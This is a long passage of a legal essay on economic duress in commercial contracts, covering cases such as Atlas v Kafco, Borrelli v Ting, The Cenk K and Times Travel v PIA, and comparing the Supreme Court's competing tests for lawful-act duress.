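Kafco, a small company that imported basketware, depended on a single carrier, Atlas, to deliver its goods to Woolworths shops. Case Judgments' *Atlas Express v Kafco* gives the agreed rate as £1.10 a carton. Atlas had misjudged the size of the cartons and found that the work did not pay, so it asked for a minimum of £440 a load, the price of carrying 400 cartons at the old rate. Kafco refused. In November 1986 Atlas sent an empty lorry with a letter saying that the driver would leave without the goods unless Kafco agreed. Kafco signed, and later refused to pay the higher charge. Mr Justice Tucker held in 1989 that Kafco had agreed under economic duress. *Atlas Express Ltd v Kafco (Importers and Distributors) Ltd*, a summary of the case, records that a refusal to carry the goods would have put Kafco out of business. Suing Atlas would have been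 of little use, because Kafco might have closed before the court gave its decision.

The supplier was also in serious trouble in *Kelsey-Hayes Co. v. Galtaco Redlaw Castings Corp.*, which Judge Cohn decided in 1990. Galtaco had a three-year contract to supply metal castings to a brake maker, Kelsey-Hayes, at fixed and then falling prices. It lost $2.41 million in seven months, decided in May 1989 to close its foundries, and offered to keep them open for several months if its customers paid 30 per cent more. Kelsey-Hayes asked six other manufacturers and concluded that it would need 18 to 24 weeks to replace the castings. Ford, one of Kelsey-Hayes's main customers, would probably have had to stop making a vehicle within five to ten days of losing its supply of brakes. Kelsey-Hayes agreed to the increase, and in June to another 30 per cent. It then withheld payment for 84 of the last 85 shipments,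 worth roughly the $2 million the increases had cost it. Cohn refused to rule for Galtaco without a trial, because a jury could reasonably find that Kelsey-Hayes had no alternative. Galtaco objected that its other customers had found new suppliers by June, but Kelsey-Hayes may have had a harder search because it needed 30 different safety-related castings, perhaps half of everything Galtaco made.

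Cohn thought the separate bad-faith claim against Galtaco appeared to lack merit, but he let the duress claim continue. On this approach, a supplier that honestly needs the money is not necessarily protected from a duress claim. This is hard to reconcile with the Restatement's example of the contractor who hits rock and may charge more to finish the cellar. Galtaco closed its foundries after the last shipment, so its threat was probably not a bluff. Some economists criticise the *Austin* test because a buyer may be worse off if the law discourages a failing supplier from staying open at a higher price.

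In *Louisiana-Pacific Corp. v. United States*, the dependent party was one of America's largest companies, which had the right to cut about 11 million board feet of timber in a Montana national forest. After an environmental group objected, the Forest Service proposed to reduce this to 8.52 million, at a lower price per unit, and said it would cancel the sale if the company did not sign. It also refused to accept a signature under protest. The company signed in April 1974, made its first formal claim almost four years later, and sued in 1979. Judge Bennett's opinion called its claim of duress "highly suspect". He thought the company could perhaps have found other timber, or refused to sign and sued in 1974, although he added that a lawsuit would not be a reasonable alternative in every case. The company did not say that the new contract had lost it money.

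Bennett still refused to decide the case without a trial, because he knew too little about how dependent the company was. He wanted to know how much other timber it could reach, how much its mills could process, and what share of its supply came from this forest and from the government. He also asked what each side had known, and whether the Forest Service was to blame for any shortage. A court could ask most of these questions about gears or castings too. Bennett treated dependence as something a party can measure and prove, whereas Loral's letter shows only that Loral felt it had no choice.

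### Recent threats to stop supply

A car-parts dispute shows how hard it can be for a buyer to protest. According to the supplier's own complaint in *Vibracoustic USA, Inc. v Nexteer Automotive Corporation*, which Judge Warren decided in October 2025, Vibracoustic threatened to stop shipping parts unless Nexteer paid more. Nexteer issued a new purchase order with the higher price and the words "under protest", but Vibracoustic refused to ship until Nexteer removed those words. Nexteer did so and paid the higher price until it had found another supplier. It then ended the contracts and withheld almost $4 million, partly to recover the increases.

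Warren decided that Vibracoustic may go to trial on its claim that Nexteer committed fraud by agreeing to a price it did not mean to pay, but he has not ruled on duress. In the Kelsey-Hayes case, Cohn wrote that a buyer must show at least some protest, so that the seller knows the buyer has not agreed freely. A dependent buyer that protests may lose its supply, but one that gives in quietly, intending to recover the money later, may be accused of fraud.

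In *Hopewell Logistics, Inc. v. Boomi, L.P.* (June 2026), a Delaware court considered a software supplier's threat to withdraw its product from a customer. The supplier, Boomi, wanted the claim dismissed before trial, so Judge Winston had to assume that Hopewell's account was true. Hopewell had used Boomi's software since 2007 to connect its computers with those of its own customers. It asked to renew in January 2024, three months before its contract expired. Boomi replied two months later and referred Hopewell to an audit team. About ten days before the contract expired, Boomi demanded "back fees" for earlier years that came to more than twelve times the new annual subscription. Hopewell's use had not increased, and Boomi had never charged such fees before.

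On the last day Hopewell asked for more time. Boomi refused and warned that Hopewell would have no legal licence after midnight. Hopewell signed, writing that it did so "under duress", and did not finish moving to another supplier until April 2025. It sued the following month. Winston held that Hopewell had a plausible case, because it could not walk away from the deal without serious disruption to its business. Boomi says that Hopewell approved the agreement by using the software for another year and buying more of it, and the judge left that argument for later.

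Austin and Galtaco had threatened to break contracts, but Boomi had only threatened not to renew one. Winston therefore also had to consider whether the terms were fair, as section 176 of the Restatement requires for its second group of threats.

### Buyers that kept no fallback

Suppose two manufacturers buy the same part. One pays a little extra to keep a second supplier ready, while the other relies on one supplier to save money. If their main suppliers both demand a higher price, the first manufacturer has a reasonable alternative and cannot claim duress. The second has none, so a court may protect it. Giving more protection to the company that prepared less seems unfair, and perhaps unwise.

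The lower appeal court in *Austin v Loral* had something like this in mind when it called Loral's fears "self-imposed, undisclosed and subjective". Fuld answered that the fears were genuine and that any company in Loral's position could reasonably have seen an emergency. He looked at what Loral could do once Austin made its threat, and did not ask whether Loral should have ordered from two suppliers the year before. Cohn took the same view of the car industry, where manufacturers keep few spare parts to save money. He thought this practice made a threat to stop deliveries more coercive, and did not treat it as a reason to refuse the manufacturers help.

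There is a good argument for this approach when the supplier has already promised to deliver, because a buyer makes a contract so that it does not have to arrange everything twice. If relying on the contract cost the buyer its legal protection, it would have to pay for a second supplier as well, and the first supplier's promise would be worth less. The approach also gives buyers little reason to go without a fallback. Loral recovered only what it had paid above the original price, and it had to wait five years. A company that could not afford the higher price in the meantime, or could not afford to sue, would still have been much better off with another supplier.

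The argument is weaker when a contract is about to end, since the customer has no promise of further supply and knows the end date in advance. Winston dealt with this by looking at who had caused the rush. Hopewell had started early and Boomi had used up most of the time, so the pressure was "not self-inflicted". A customer that did nothing until the final week would presumably have found it much harder to persuade her.

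Whirlpool's position was closer to that one. According to the law firm Butzel (2013), a supplier, Grigoleit, announced that it would end its contracts in three months unless Whirlpool agreed to much higher prices. Whirlpool did not negotiate seriously or prepare another source, and it accepted a revised deal when the time ran out. The court rejected its claim of duress. But Whirlpool might have lost even if it had spent those three months looking for another supplier, because Grigoleit was threatening to use a right to terminate, and Michigan judges have traditionally required an unlawful threat.

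## Borrelli v Ting (2010) and The Cenk K (2012): creating the other side's weakness

In *Borrelli v Ting* and *The Cenk K*, the pressing party created the other side's dependence and then used it, whereas a company that relies on a single supplier has usually chosen to do so. In both cases, the pressing party already owed the other side a duty or faced a claim from it, and then did something that removed the other side's alternatives. It made its demand only when a deadline was close and the other side could no longer refuse without serious loss. Both times, it demanded that the other side give up its legal claims.

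### Ting and the liquidators of Akai

Akai Holdings controlled a group of electronics companies with reported assets of more than $2 billion in January 1999. It collapsed late that year, owing over $1 billion more than it owned. Courts in Hong Kong and Bermuda ordered it to be wound up, and liquidators began to recover what they could for its creditors. Lord Saville (2010) gave the judgment in *Cosimo Borelli and others v James Henry Ting and others* for the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda.

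James Ting had been Akai's chairman and chief executive, and the winding-up rules required him to help the liquidators. He missed meetings, ignored their questions and never explained why three years of the company's books had disappeared.

The liquidators had very little money to investigate, so they planned to raise about HK$46.6 million by transferring Akai's stock exchange listing to a company called Hang Ten. The scheme needed court approval and the votes of three quarters, by value, of the shares voted at a shareholders' meeting. Ting controlled two companies that held 5.2 per cent of Akai's shares, but their votes were enough to defeat the scheme, presumably because few other shareholders voted.

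At the meeting on 25 November 2002, the chairman refused to let lawyers vote for Ting's companies because Ting had not authorised them in the proper form. Ting, who was in Shanghai, had someone in Hong Kong type up board resolutions backdated by eleven days and forge Ting's signature on them. The lawyers then voted against the scheme. The chairman marked the votes as disputed, and the liquidators asked the Bermuda court to disallow them. Ting got his messenger to swear falsely that the signatures were genuine.

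Hang Ten could withdraw if the scheme did not have approval by 31 December, and the stock exchange would not accept another buyer. The first judge stepped aside after Ting and his companies objected to him. The second judge broke her arm, and her replacement also stepped aside after further objections, so nobody could decide the dispute in time. Without the scheme, the liquidators would probably have had to give up, and the creditors would have lost any real chance of recovering money.

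On 30 December they settled. Ting's companies dropped their opposition, and the liquidators promised to stop investigating him for possible legal claims and never to sue him over Akai, even on claims they did not yet know about. The court approved the scheme the same day, and the liquidators received their money the next day.

In 2005 the liquidators saw documents that the Hong Kong police had seized, and in 2006 they sued Ting, alleging that he had taken about HK$407.8 million from the company. Ting asked the Bermuda courts to hold the liquidators to the settlement. The Chief Justice of Bermuda refused, mainly because of what Ting had concealed, but an appeal court reversed his decision. In July 2010 the Privy Council decided for the liquidators on the ground of economic duress.

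### The scrap cargo and the substitute ship

The dispute about the *Cenk Kaptanoglu*, or *Cenk K*, developed in less than four weeks. Mondaq's *Progress Bulk Carriers Limited v. Tube City IMS LLC (Cenk K)* gives most of the dates. On 2 April 2009, Progress Bulk Carriers (the owners) agreed to use the ship to carry shredded scrap metal from the United States to China for Tube City (the charterers). Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Progress Bulk Carriers Ltd v Tube City IMS LLC (The “Cenk Kaptanoglu”)* records that the contract set loading for between 15 and 21 April and gave the owners no right to substitute another ship. The charterers had already sold the scrap to Chinese buyers, who had to approve the ship and wanted the cargo shipped by 30 April.

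On 7 April the owners hired the ship out to another customer, Daewoo, without telling the charterers, who found out nine days later. The breach was serious enough for the charterers to end the contract, but they did not. On 18 April the owners promised to find another ship that could load between 27 and 30 April, and to compensate the charterers for their losses. The charterers relied on these promises and did not look for a ship themselves.

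The owners eventually offered the *Agia*, which would load late. The Chinese buyers agreed to wait until 15 May, but only at a lower price. The owners then offered to reduce the freight by one or two dollars a tonne. The *Cenk K* was a 37,000-tonne ship, according to TradeWinds, so a $2 discount would have been worth at most about $74,000. The charterers protested that they would lose far more on the sale. They told the owners that they would take the discount and reserve their right to claim damages, and then accepted the buyers' lower price.

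Later that day, 28 April, the owners made a "take it or leave it" offer of the *Agia* at $2 a tonne off if the charterers waived all claims arising from the substitution and the delay. By then the charterers had barges waiting on the Mississippi. Lee, in *Compromise and Coercion*, also mentions a rapidly falling market, mounting charges for delay and a real risk of breaking the sale contract. The charterers accepted under protest and went to arbitration. A majority of the arbitrators held that they could cancel the waiver because of economic duress, and Mr Justice Cooke upheld the award in the English High Court in February 2012.

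### Why the final threat did not have to be unlawful

The owners' main argument was that they had not threatened anything unlawful. They had never bound themselves to supply the *Agia*, so refusing to supply her would not have been a breach of contract. On their account, they had only taken advantage of the market.

Cooke agreed that the arbitrators had found no binding agreement about the *Agia*. But he called the owners' original breach "the root cause of the problem", in a passage that the UK Supreme Court later quoted. He thought it would be "very odd" if a threatened breach could amount to duress but a past breach could not, even when the party in breach had then left its victim with no realistic choice except to waive its rights.

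This seems right. Suppose the owners had warned the charterers on 6 April that the ship would go to Daewoo unless the charterers paid more, and the charterers could not have found another ship in time. That would have been an ordinary case of duress, much like Austin's threat to stop delivering gears. Breaking the contract first and bargaining afterwards should not leave the owners better off.

The law is simpler when the final threat is itself a breach. Lester Aldridge, a law firm, describes a London arbitration in which a ship's owners refused to unload a cargo until the charterers accepted the owners' figure for delay charges at the loading port. Those charges were not due until twenty banking days after unloading, and the owners had no right to withhold the cargo. The tribunal could therefore find the refusal illegitimate without asking who had made the charterers vulnerable.

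In *Borrelli*, Lord Saville relied on how Ting had put the liquidators in this position, which was by opposing the scheme for no good reason and supporting that opposition with forgery and false evidence. He did not say whether Ting's final threat was lawful. Lord Burrows later treated it as lawful in the UK Supreme Court, reasoning that Ting was free to delay the scheme through his shareholding. But nobody had suggested that a judge would have let his companies' votes stand, so it is doubtful how much freedom he had.

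### Deception and bargaining strength

A shareholder can use a small holding to get a very good price without committing duress. In *Dold v Murphy*, a 2020 New Zealand case that the UK Supreme Court discussed, Mr Murphy owned 6.2 per cent of a tourism company, slightly more than Ting's companies held in Akai. When a buyer offered 112 million Australian dollars for the whole company, Murphy refused to sell unless each of the other two shareholders paid him an extra 2 million. They agreed, and one of them later tried to recover his money. He lost, because Murphy "was entitled to act in his own self-interest". Murphy's consent was as necessary to the sale as Ting's was to the scheme, but Murphy had done nothing wrong to make it necessary, and the other two could have kept their shares.

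The owners of the *Cenk K* helped create the strong position they used against the charterers. If they had admitted on 18 April that they had no ship to offer, the charterers would have had twelve days to look for another before the final shipment date. The charterers might not have found one, but the owners' promise gave them a good reason not to look. The arbitrators said that the owners had lulled them into a "false sense of security". A party that suffers a breach normally has to take reasonable steps to limit its loss, but as Lee explains, the arbitrators held that the charterers did not have to look for another ship because they had reasonably relied on the owners.

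Ting's forgery also used up time. Without the forged resolutions, the lawyers could not have voted at the meeting, and a judge might have had no disputed votes to consider in December. The false statement about the signatures then helped him keep up his opposition until the deadline was too close.

Each demand would also have protected the party making it from the consequences of its earlier conduct. Ting wanted to end an investigation that he had been obstructing for two years, and the owners wanted to escape liability for giving the ship to someone else. If courts enforced such releases, a party in breach could gain by making the effects of its breach worse. Lord Saville doubted that Ting had given any consideration, because he had offered only to stop acting in bad faith. His reasoning resembles the rule that defeated the fishermen in Alaska, but the Privy Council did not need to decide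 the point.

It is less clear how much wrongdoing is enough. Mondaq's commentary on *The Cenk K* suggests that pressure is likely to be illegitimate whenever a party creates the other side's predicament by a serious breach and then tries to use it to get a better settlement. This could cover many settlements, because a party in breach usually hopes to pay less than it owes and its victim often needs money quickly. Cooke relied on the misleading assurances as well as the breach, so a narrower reading fits his judgment better.

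He did not draw a sharp line, however. He asked whether the conduct was "socially or morally unacceptable", and thought that the worse it was, the more likely the pressure was illegitimate. The phrase came from an earlier case, in which Lord Justice Steyn also warned judges against setting too high a standard. In *The Continued Obscurity of Economic Duress*, Conte criticises *Borrelli* for similar vagueness, arguing that the highest courts keep drawing "fuzzy outlines" where businesses need certainty. The Supreme Court later disagreed about how far the two decisions went.

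### If the weakness had arisen by accident

Some of the other side's weakness in both cases was bad luck. In Borrelli the judge broke an arm, and in The Cenk K the market fell. This did not help Ting or the owners, because their own conduct had exposed the other side to that bad luck. Lord Saville reasoned that if Ting had cooperated and had not opposed the scheme for selfish reasons, nobody would have needed a settlement.

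The result would probably have been different if the problem had been an accident. Suppose a storm had wrecked the *Cenk K*, the contract had excused the owners, and they had then offered the *Agia* at a very high price. The charterers might have needed the *Agia* just as badly, but there would have been no breach and so no claim to waive. The owners' argument about market forces would have been much stronger, because Cooke's answer to it was that the owners had caused the problem themselves.

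Courts sometimes help the victim of an accident. In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), a ship's captain in an emergency accepted a tug's extortionate price, and the court reduced it drastically. But Lord Hodge observed in the UK Supreme Court that that result may depend on special rules about rescue at sea.

According to Building Law Monthly's *Economic Duress and Illegitimate Pressure*, the owners of the *Cenk K* acknowledged that giving the ship to another customer had been a mistake. It was still a breach, because a party can break a contract by mistake. The owners could have remedied it by keeping their promises of a substitute ship and full compensation, but they used the charterers' difficulty to avoid paying.

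### If nobody had made a demand

Duress is a reason to cancel an agreement, so if nobody makes a demand, there may be no agreement to cancel. The charterers had been willing to take the *Agia* at the reduced freight and claim the rest of their losses later. If the owners had agreed to this, the charterers could have brought an ordinary claim for damages without relying on duress.

The liquidators would have been worse off if Ting had asked for nothing. The Chief Justice found that he had opposed the scheme "solely so as to defeat" it and leave them without funds to investigate him. If he had kept opposing it for another two days, Hang Ten could have withdrawn, and the investigation would probably have ended without any settlement. The liquidators would have kept their right to sue him but had no money to find out what he had done. Duress gives no remedy against a party that makes another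 helpless and demands nothing, though other rules deal with forgery and false evidence.

### Proving that someone meant to create a weakness

The owners of the *Cenk K* may have meant what they promised on 18 April and changed their minds when they saw how much keeping the promise would cost. The arbitrators did not expressly find that the owners had acted in bad faith, but Cooke understood the award to mean that they "had manoeuvred the charterers" into a weak position in order to drive a hard bargain. The evidence was mainly the order of events. The owners secretly chartered the ship to someone else, made promises that stopped the charterers from looking elsewhere, and broke those promises when it was too late to find another ship.

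This is strong evidence that the owners exploited the delay, but weaker evidence that they planned to when they made their promises. The arbitrators were not unanimous. Cooke had to decide only whether they could properly reach their conclusion, but he added that he thought it was correct.

The evidence against Ting was much stronger. Ting did not testify at the six-day trial, though his lawyer did. He had avoided the liquidators' questions for years and had no honest reason to oppose the scheme. A shareholder with a genuine objection would have had little need for a false witness.

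Even so, it was unclear what Ting had planned. The liquidators argued that he had opposed the scheme only to get a release from their claims, which suggests that he wanted a deal all along. The Chief Justice found that he wanted to cut off their funds, which suggests that he would have been content without a deal. The Privy Council did not have to choose between these explanations, because Ting was trying to avoid responsibility either way. A dependent party may therefore succeed without proving that the pressing party had its eventual demand in mind from the start.

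Evidence of this kind can take years to appear. The liquidators challenged the settlement in February 2006, more than three years after signing it. Ting argued that they should have acted as soon as they had the money from the scheme, when they were no longer under pressure. The *Atlantic Baron*'s owners had lost because of a much shorter delay. But Lord Saville found nothing to suggest that the liquidators had led Ting to believe they accepted the settlement, and he did not think it unfair for them to wait until they had evidence of large thefts.

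Ting also argued that it was too late to cancel the settlement, because the scheme had gone through and nobody could restore the parties to their positions in December 2002. Lord Saville replied that Ting had created those positions by illegitimate means. Cancelling the settlement put the parties where they would have been if he had not used those means.

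## Times Travel v PIA (2021): lawful pressure from a sole supplier

In *Borrelli v Ting* and *The Cenk K*, the party applying pressure had lied or broken a promise before it made its final demand. But if a contract lets a sole supplier cut deliveries or leave at short notice, the supplier can bring its customer close to ruin without breaking any rule. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether this could be duress. The case concerned a Birmingham travel agent that had signed away its claims against Pakistan International Airlines (PIA).

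### The agent and the airline

Times Travel was a travel agent that sold almost nothing but PIA tickets, and PIA was the only airline with direct flights between the UK and Pakistan. The two had worked together since 2006, and PIA could end the contract on a month's notice. PIA's barrister accepted that the contract was one-sided and said Times Travel had taken the risk of building its business almost entirely on one airline, without legal safeguards.

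In February 2011 several of PIA's British agents sued it for unpaid commission, and PIA put pressure on Times Travel not to join them. In early September 2012 PIA showed a draft of a new agreement to Asrar Ahmad, who ran Times Travel with his son. He asked to take a copy away to read it carefully, discuss it with his son and get legal advice, but PIA refused. On 14 September it gave all its UK agents notice that their contracts would end on 31 October, and offered them new terms. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. Times Travel signed the new agreement on 24 September.

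The new agreement released PIA from all claims for past commission. The largest, for a basic commission of 9 per cent on tickets sold after October 2010, came to about £1.2 million before interest. Two others were for an extra commission, worth roughly £250,000 to £300,000, and for £56,639 in commission on fuel surcharges. At the end of 2014 Times Travel sued to cancel the agreement and recover this money. The trial judge held that, without the release, PIA would have owed the basic commission and the commission on fuel surcharges. After giving credit for some £435,000 it had already received, Times Travel stood to recover more than £800,000.

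The trial judge let Times Travel cancel the agreement for duress, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision. In August 2021 all five Supreme Court judges ruled against Times Travel, though they did not all give the same reasons.

Both sides accepted that PIA's pressure had caused Times Travel to sign, and that Times Travel had no reasonable alternative. The only question was whether the pressure was illegitimate, and PIA had applied it only through lawful acts and threats. Times Travel signed because it was about to run out of tickets. PIA had also broken the old contract by withholding commission, but Times Travel did not argue that the breach had made it sign.

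Nobody faulted Times Travel for relying on one airline without keeping an alternative. The lack of safeguards in its contract did hurt it, by leaving PIA free to cut its supply of tickets. If the contract had guaranteed 300 tickets a fortnight, the cut would have been a breach, and the case would have been much closer to Austin's threat to stop delivering gears.

### The stolen cigarettes

The leading appeal on lawful-act duress between companies was *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994). CTN ordered cigarettes from Gallaher, the sole distributor in England of several popular brands. Gallaher delivered them to the wrong CTN warehouse, and thieves took them before Gallaher could move them. Gallaher wrongly believed that CTN bore the loss and demanded the £17,000 price. CTN paid only when Gallaher threatened to stop giving it credit on future orders.

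Lord Justice Steyn rejected CTN's claim of duress because of three features of the case. First, CTN and Gallaher were trading companies dealing at arm's length, and it was for Parliament to control monopolies. Second, Gallaher was free to refuse credit for any reason or none. Third, Gallaher honestly believed that CTN owed the money, a belief he called "critically important". He thought lawful-act duress would be rare between companies, but deliberately did not say "never".

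Another judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, was uneasy about the result because by the time of the appeal Gallaher knew it had never been entitled to the £17,000 but was still keeping the money. Gallaher had not known this when it made the threat, so Steyn did not have to decide what would have happened if it had. The Supreme Court judges later disagreed about the answer.

### Lord Hodge's test

Lord Hodge, writing for himself and three other judges, traced lawful-act duress to equity, a body of rules that English judges developed alongside the common law, partly to stop people from relying on their strict legal rights unfairly. Under his test, lawful pressure is illegitimate only if the party applying it behaved so reprehensibly that it would be unconscionable for that party to enforce the contract. He identified two kinds of case in which English courts had found lawful pressure illegitimate.

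One is the use of knowledge of a crime to obtain an agreement. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son forged his father's signature on promissory notes. The bank's representatives told the father that they could not hush up a crime for which his son might be transported for life, and the father took on the debt. Reporting a forger is lawful, but the House of Lords would not let the bank keep an agreement obtained this way. In a 1937 case, a man signed a guarantee for a finance company because he feared that his brother's prosecution would kill their sick father.

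In the other kind of case, the party applying pressure already faces a claim. It uses illegitimate means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position, which forces the claimant to give up the claim. Lord Hodge's two examples were *Borrelli*, which involved forgery, and *The Cenk K*, which involved misleading assurances.

He thought PIA's conduct fell well short of this. It had given proper notice, reduced the allocation as the contract allowed, and told the agent to take the new terms or leave them. He called this "hard-nosed commercial negotiation" by a monopoly supplier. There was no finding that PIA had deceived the agent or acted in bad faith.

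He did not discuss PIA's refusal to let Ahmad take the draft away. This is a little surprising, because elsewhere in his judgment he mentioned a Canadian case in which the court gave weight to a consultant having been allowed to do that. The refusal was lawful, but it is hard to see an honest commercial reason for keeping a contract from the other side's lawyer.

### Lord Burrows's test

Lord Burrows wanted a narrower question that a court could answer from evidence. He reasoned that when a threat is lawful, judges should ask whether the demand was justified. A demand made out of commercial self-interest normally is. But a demand that someone waive a claim is unjustified if two conditions are met:

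- the pressing party deliberately created or increased the other side's vulnerability to the demand;
- it made a bad-faith demand, which here means that it did not genuinely believe it had a defence to the claim, and in fact it had none.

In his view, PIA's cut in the allocation from 300 to 60 met the first condition. Times Travel failed on the second because the trial judge had found that PIA genuinely, though wrongly, believed it had replaced the 9 per cent commission with a different way of paying its agents. Under this test, an honest belief defeats the claim, even if the belief is unreasonable.

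The trial judge thought the claim about fuel surcharges so strong that Times Travel could have won it without a trial. He also found that PIA had served its notice and drawn up the new terms to make its agents lose their existing claims. But he did not find that PIA had acted in bad faith, saying that "different minds might take different views". Neither side had proved its case on PIA's good faith, and because the burden of proof was on Times Travel, it lost on that point.

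Lord Burrows denied that this would let a company escape just by saying it believed in its defence. The less reasonable the belief, the more evidence a court will want, and if the belief is manifestly unreasonable, the company may in practice have to prove that it was sincere. It is not obvious why PIA did not have to prove this for the surcharges. Lord Burrows considered that claim trivial compared with the other two, and Times Travel's barrister accepted that the findings of fact could not be reopened. The judgment therefore leaves open what happens when a party demands a release from several claims knowing it has no answer to one of them.

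### If PIA had known that it owed the money

Loke and Sin (2022), in *Constructing Lawful Act Duress*, trace the disagreement to how judges should decide whether pressure is illegitimate. Judges can look at all the circumstances or ask specifically what makes the demand unjustified. The choice made no difference to Times Travel, but it would have if PIA had known it owed the £1.2 million. Lord Burrows would then have let the agent cancel the agreement, while Lord Hodge would not have.

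Lord Hodge's main argument was that a monopolist may charge what it likes for a new contract. PIA could have asked for a large fee before reappointing the agent, and even Lord Burrows agreed that this would not be duress. Lord Hodge saw no difference in principle between such a fee and a waiver of the same value. Lord Burrows replied that nobody has a right to a new contract at a particular price, whereas the agent already had a right to its commission. In his view, a party acts dishonestly if it uses its power to remove a right it knows the other party has, but not if it merely asks a high price.

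Lord Hodge seems right in money terms, since the agent is equally badly off either way. But the order of events also matters, because an agent that already has its £1.2 million can survive for longer without tickets and may have time to find other work. By withholding the money, the airline makes the agent easier to threaten.

Lord Hodge also doubted that the bad-faith test would be very useful. Companies often argue about a claim without a clear idea of their rights, because they expect to settle. If a company's lawyers give it a modest chance of success, it does not know that it has no defence. The dependent party would have to prove what the other side believed, which is difficult without a revealing document or a candid witness.

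Lord Burrows thought words such as "reprehensible" and "unconscionable" were far less certain than his own test. He also pointed out that PIA's conduct appeared to fit Lord Hodge's second category. The airline had withheld a large sum, then cut the ticket supply to weaken the agent, then demanded a waiver. PIA's monopoly had already left the agent weak, but Lord Burrows did not see why that should make the agent's claim less deserving.

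They disagreed about the cigarette case for the same reason. If Gallaher had known that CTN owed nothing, Lord Burrows would have made Gallaher return the £17,000, even though it had done nothing to create CTN's dependence. Lord Hodge thought that using a monopoly to collect a false debt would still not be duress without something more. His view would leave CTN unprotected because it was not deceived. If CTN had believed a fraudulent invoice, it might have sued for deceit, but it knew the bill was wrong and paid because it needed the credit.

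### Why the judges were cautious

All five judges wanted to keep lawful-act duress rare in business. Companies around the world choose English commercial law partly for its reputation for certainty. If a court could cancel any agreement that one side had signed reluctantly, a settlement would be worth much less. Lord Burrows quoted the legal scholar Peter Birks, who warned that once lawful threats can count as duress, judges have to decide which pressures offend social morality.

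Lord Hodge relied on the fact that English law has no general principle of good faith in contracting and no doctrine that cancels a contract because one side was much stronger. A monopoly supplier may refuse to deal or may offer harsh terms. Parliament can restrain it through competition law, and judges might upset the detailed distinctions in that law if they made their own rules about monopolies.

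This is a reasonable division of labour, but it works only if the legislation covers the case. The judges did not consider whether competition law would have given Times Travel a remedy. Times Travel had won at trial on a separate claim that PIA had broken a collateral contract (a side agreement), but it had to choose between that remedy and cancellation, and it chose cancellation. It could also have argued that the agreement it wanted to cancel was an unconscionable bargain, but it never did.

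### Whether lawful-act duress should exist

Some scholars wanted the Supreme Court to abolish lawful-act duress. Graham Virgo argued that only unlawful threats should count, and that courts could deal with outrageous lawful ones under the rules on unconscionable conduct. Paul Davies and William Day pointed out that few reported cases had applied the doctrine. They concluded that abolishing it would leave no gap and would save companies from expensive lawsuits about its limits. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *Lawful act economic duress* (2021), Davies was later one of the lawyers who won the appeal for PIA.

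The Supreme Court kept the doctrine of lawful act duress. Lord Burrows noted that earlier judges had chosen the word "illegitimate" when they could have said "unlawful". He also drew an analogy with blackmail, which can consist of a threat to do something lawful, such as reporting a real crime to the police. It would be very odd if the criminal law punished such a threat while contract law ignored it. Finally, he relied on decided cases, from the forged notes case of 1866 to *The Cenk K*.

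Other rules may not fill the gap. *The Test for Lawful but Illegitimate Pressure* (Garske 2026) uses the liquidators in *Borrelli* as an example of victims whom those rules would miss. The law on unconscionable dealing protects people who cannot properly judge their own interests, but the liquidators judged theirs very well.

Chen-Wishart (2024), in *Schrödinger's Lawful Act Duress*, thinks the Supreme Court kept the doctrine in name but left it with no content. Undue influence and other rules already cover threats to expose a crime. The two cases of manoeuvring both involved earlier unlawful acts, so judges could treat them as ordinary duress. She thinks Lord Burrows's extra ground effectively requires fraud. Abolitionists make almost the same observation, but she would give the doctrine more content instead of abolishing it. Her test would ask whether the party applying the pressure was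 honest, dealt fairly and respected the purpose of the original contract.

### Criticism of the two tests

On Chen-Wishart's approach, Times Travel should have won. She objects that the decision lets a company break a contract, refuse to pay what it owes, and escape the debt as soon as the other side needs a new contract. This is the strongest criticism of Lord Hodge's test, because he would have reached the same result even if PIA had known that it owed the money. Her claim that there was ample evidence of bad faith is less convincing, because it fits the fuel surcharges but not the much larger claim, where the trial judge expressly accepted that PIA's belief was genuine.

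Hausfeld's *Supreme Court curtails the scope of economic duress* (2021) calls the judgment clear but "disappointingly conservative", because the majority offered no principle for extending the doctrine. Hausfeld, a law firm, had acted for a parliamentary group on fair business banking that intervened in the appeal.

Garske defends Lord Hodge, arguing that the agent's real problem was the one-sided contract it had agreed to, and that this would have been just as true if PIA had known it owed the commission. The airline could have let the contract end and then refused to sign another until the agent waived its claims. Garske answers the complaint that "unconscionable" is too vague by noting that judges already apply the word in many other areas of law. He compares it with the rule that lets a cricket umpire penalise unfair play, which is not thought to have damaged the laws of cricket. The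 comparison is less helpful to a company that must decide the same day whether to sign, since a court may not rule for several years, and Times Travel waited almost nine.

He objects that Lord Burrows's test of bad faith depends on what the pressing party believed when it made its demand, and not on how it came to be able to make one. The forgery mattered most in *Borrelli*, and the false assurances in *The Cenk K*. Bad faith also cannot explain the older cases about threats to prosecute, though Lord Burrows did not mean it to. The first objection has less force where the demand is for a waiver, because Lord Burrows then considers whether the pressing party created or increased the other party's weakness. Lord Burrows was more willing to drop that condition when someone knowingly demands payment of a false debt, as in his version of the cigarette case.

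James Edelman and Elise Bant suggest a different test, which asks whether the threat is out of proportion to the legitimate interest that the party making it has in what it demands. Garske responds with a variation on *The Cenk K*. In it, the charterers turn the owners down and go to a second shipowner, who will supply a vessel only if they waive an old claim about an unrelated contract. A test of proportion would treat the two shipowners alike because the threat and the interest behind it are the same, even though only the first shipowner had put the charterers in difficulty.

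Iona Branford and Jodi Gardner would treat a lawful threat as illegitimate if it is directly related to earlier unlawful conduct by the party making it. Times Travel would have won under this test, because PIA used its threat to escape liability for its own breach. Garske objects that the test conflicts with the Supreme Court's decision, but that doesn't answer those who think the decision was wrong. His stronger objection is that the test would discourage settlements. A company that honestly disputed a debt and then settled could have the settlement reopened years later if a court decided that it had owed the money all along.

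### English cases since 2021

The UK Supreme Court returned to duress in *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023). A trustee acting for Russia claimed repayment of Ukrainian bonds with a face value of $3 billion and asked for judgment without a trial. Ukraine said Russia had forced it to issue the bonds by restricting trade and threatening to use military force.

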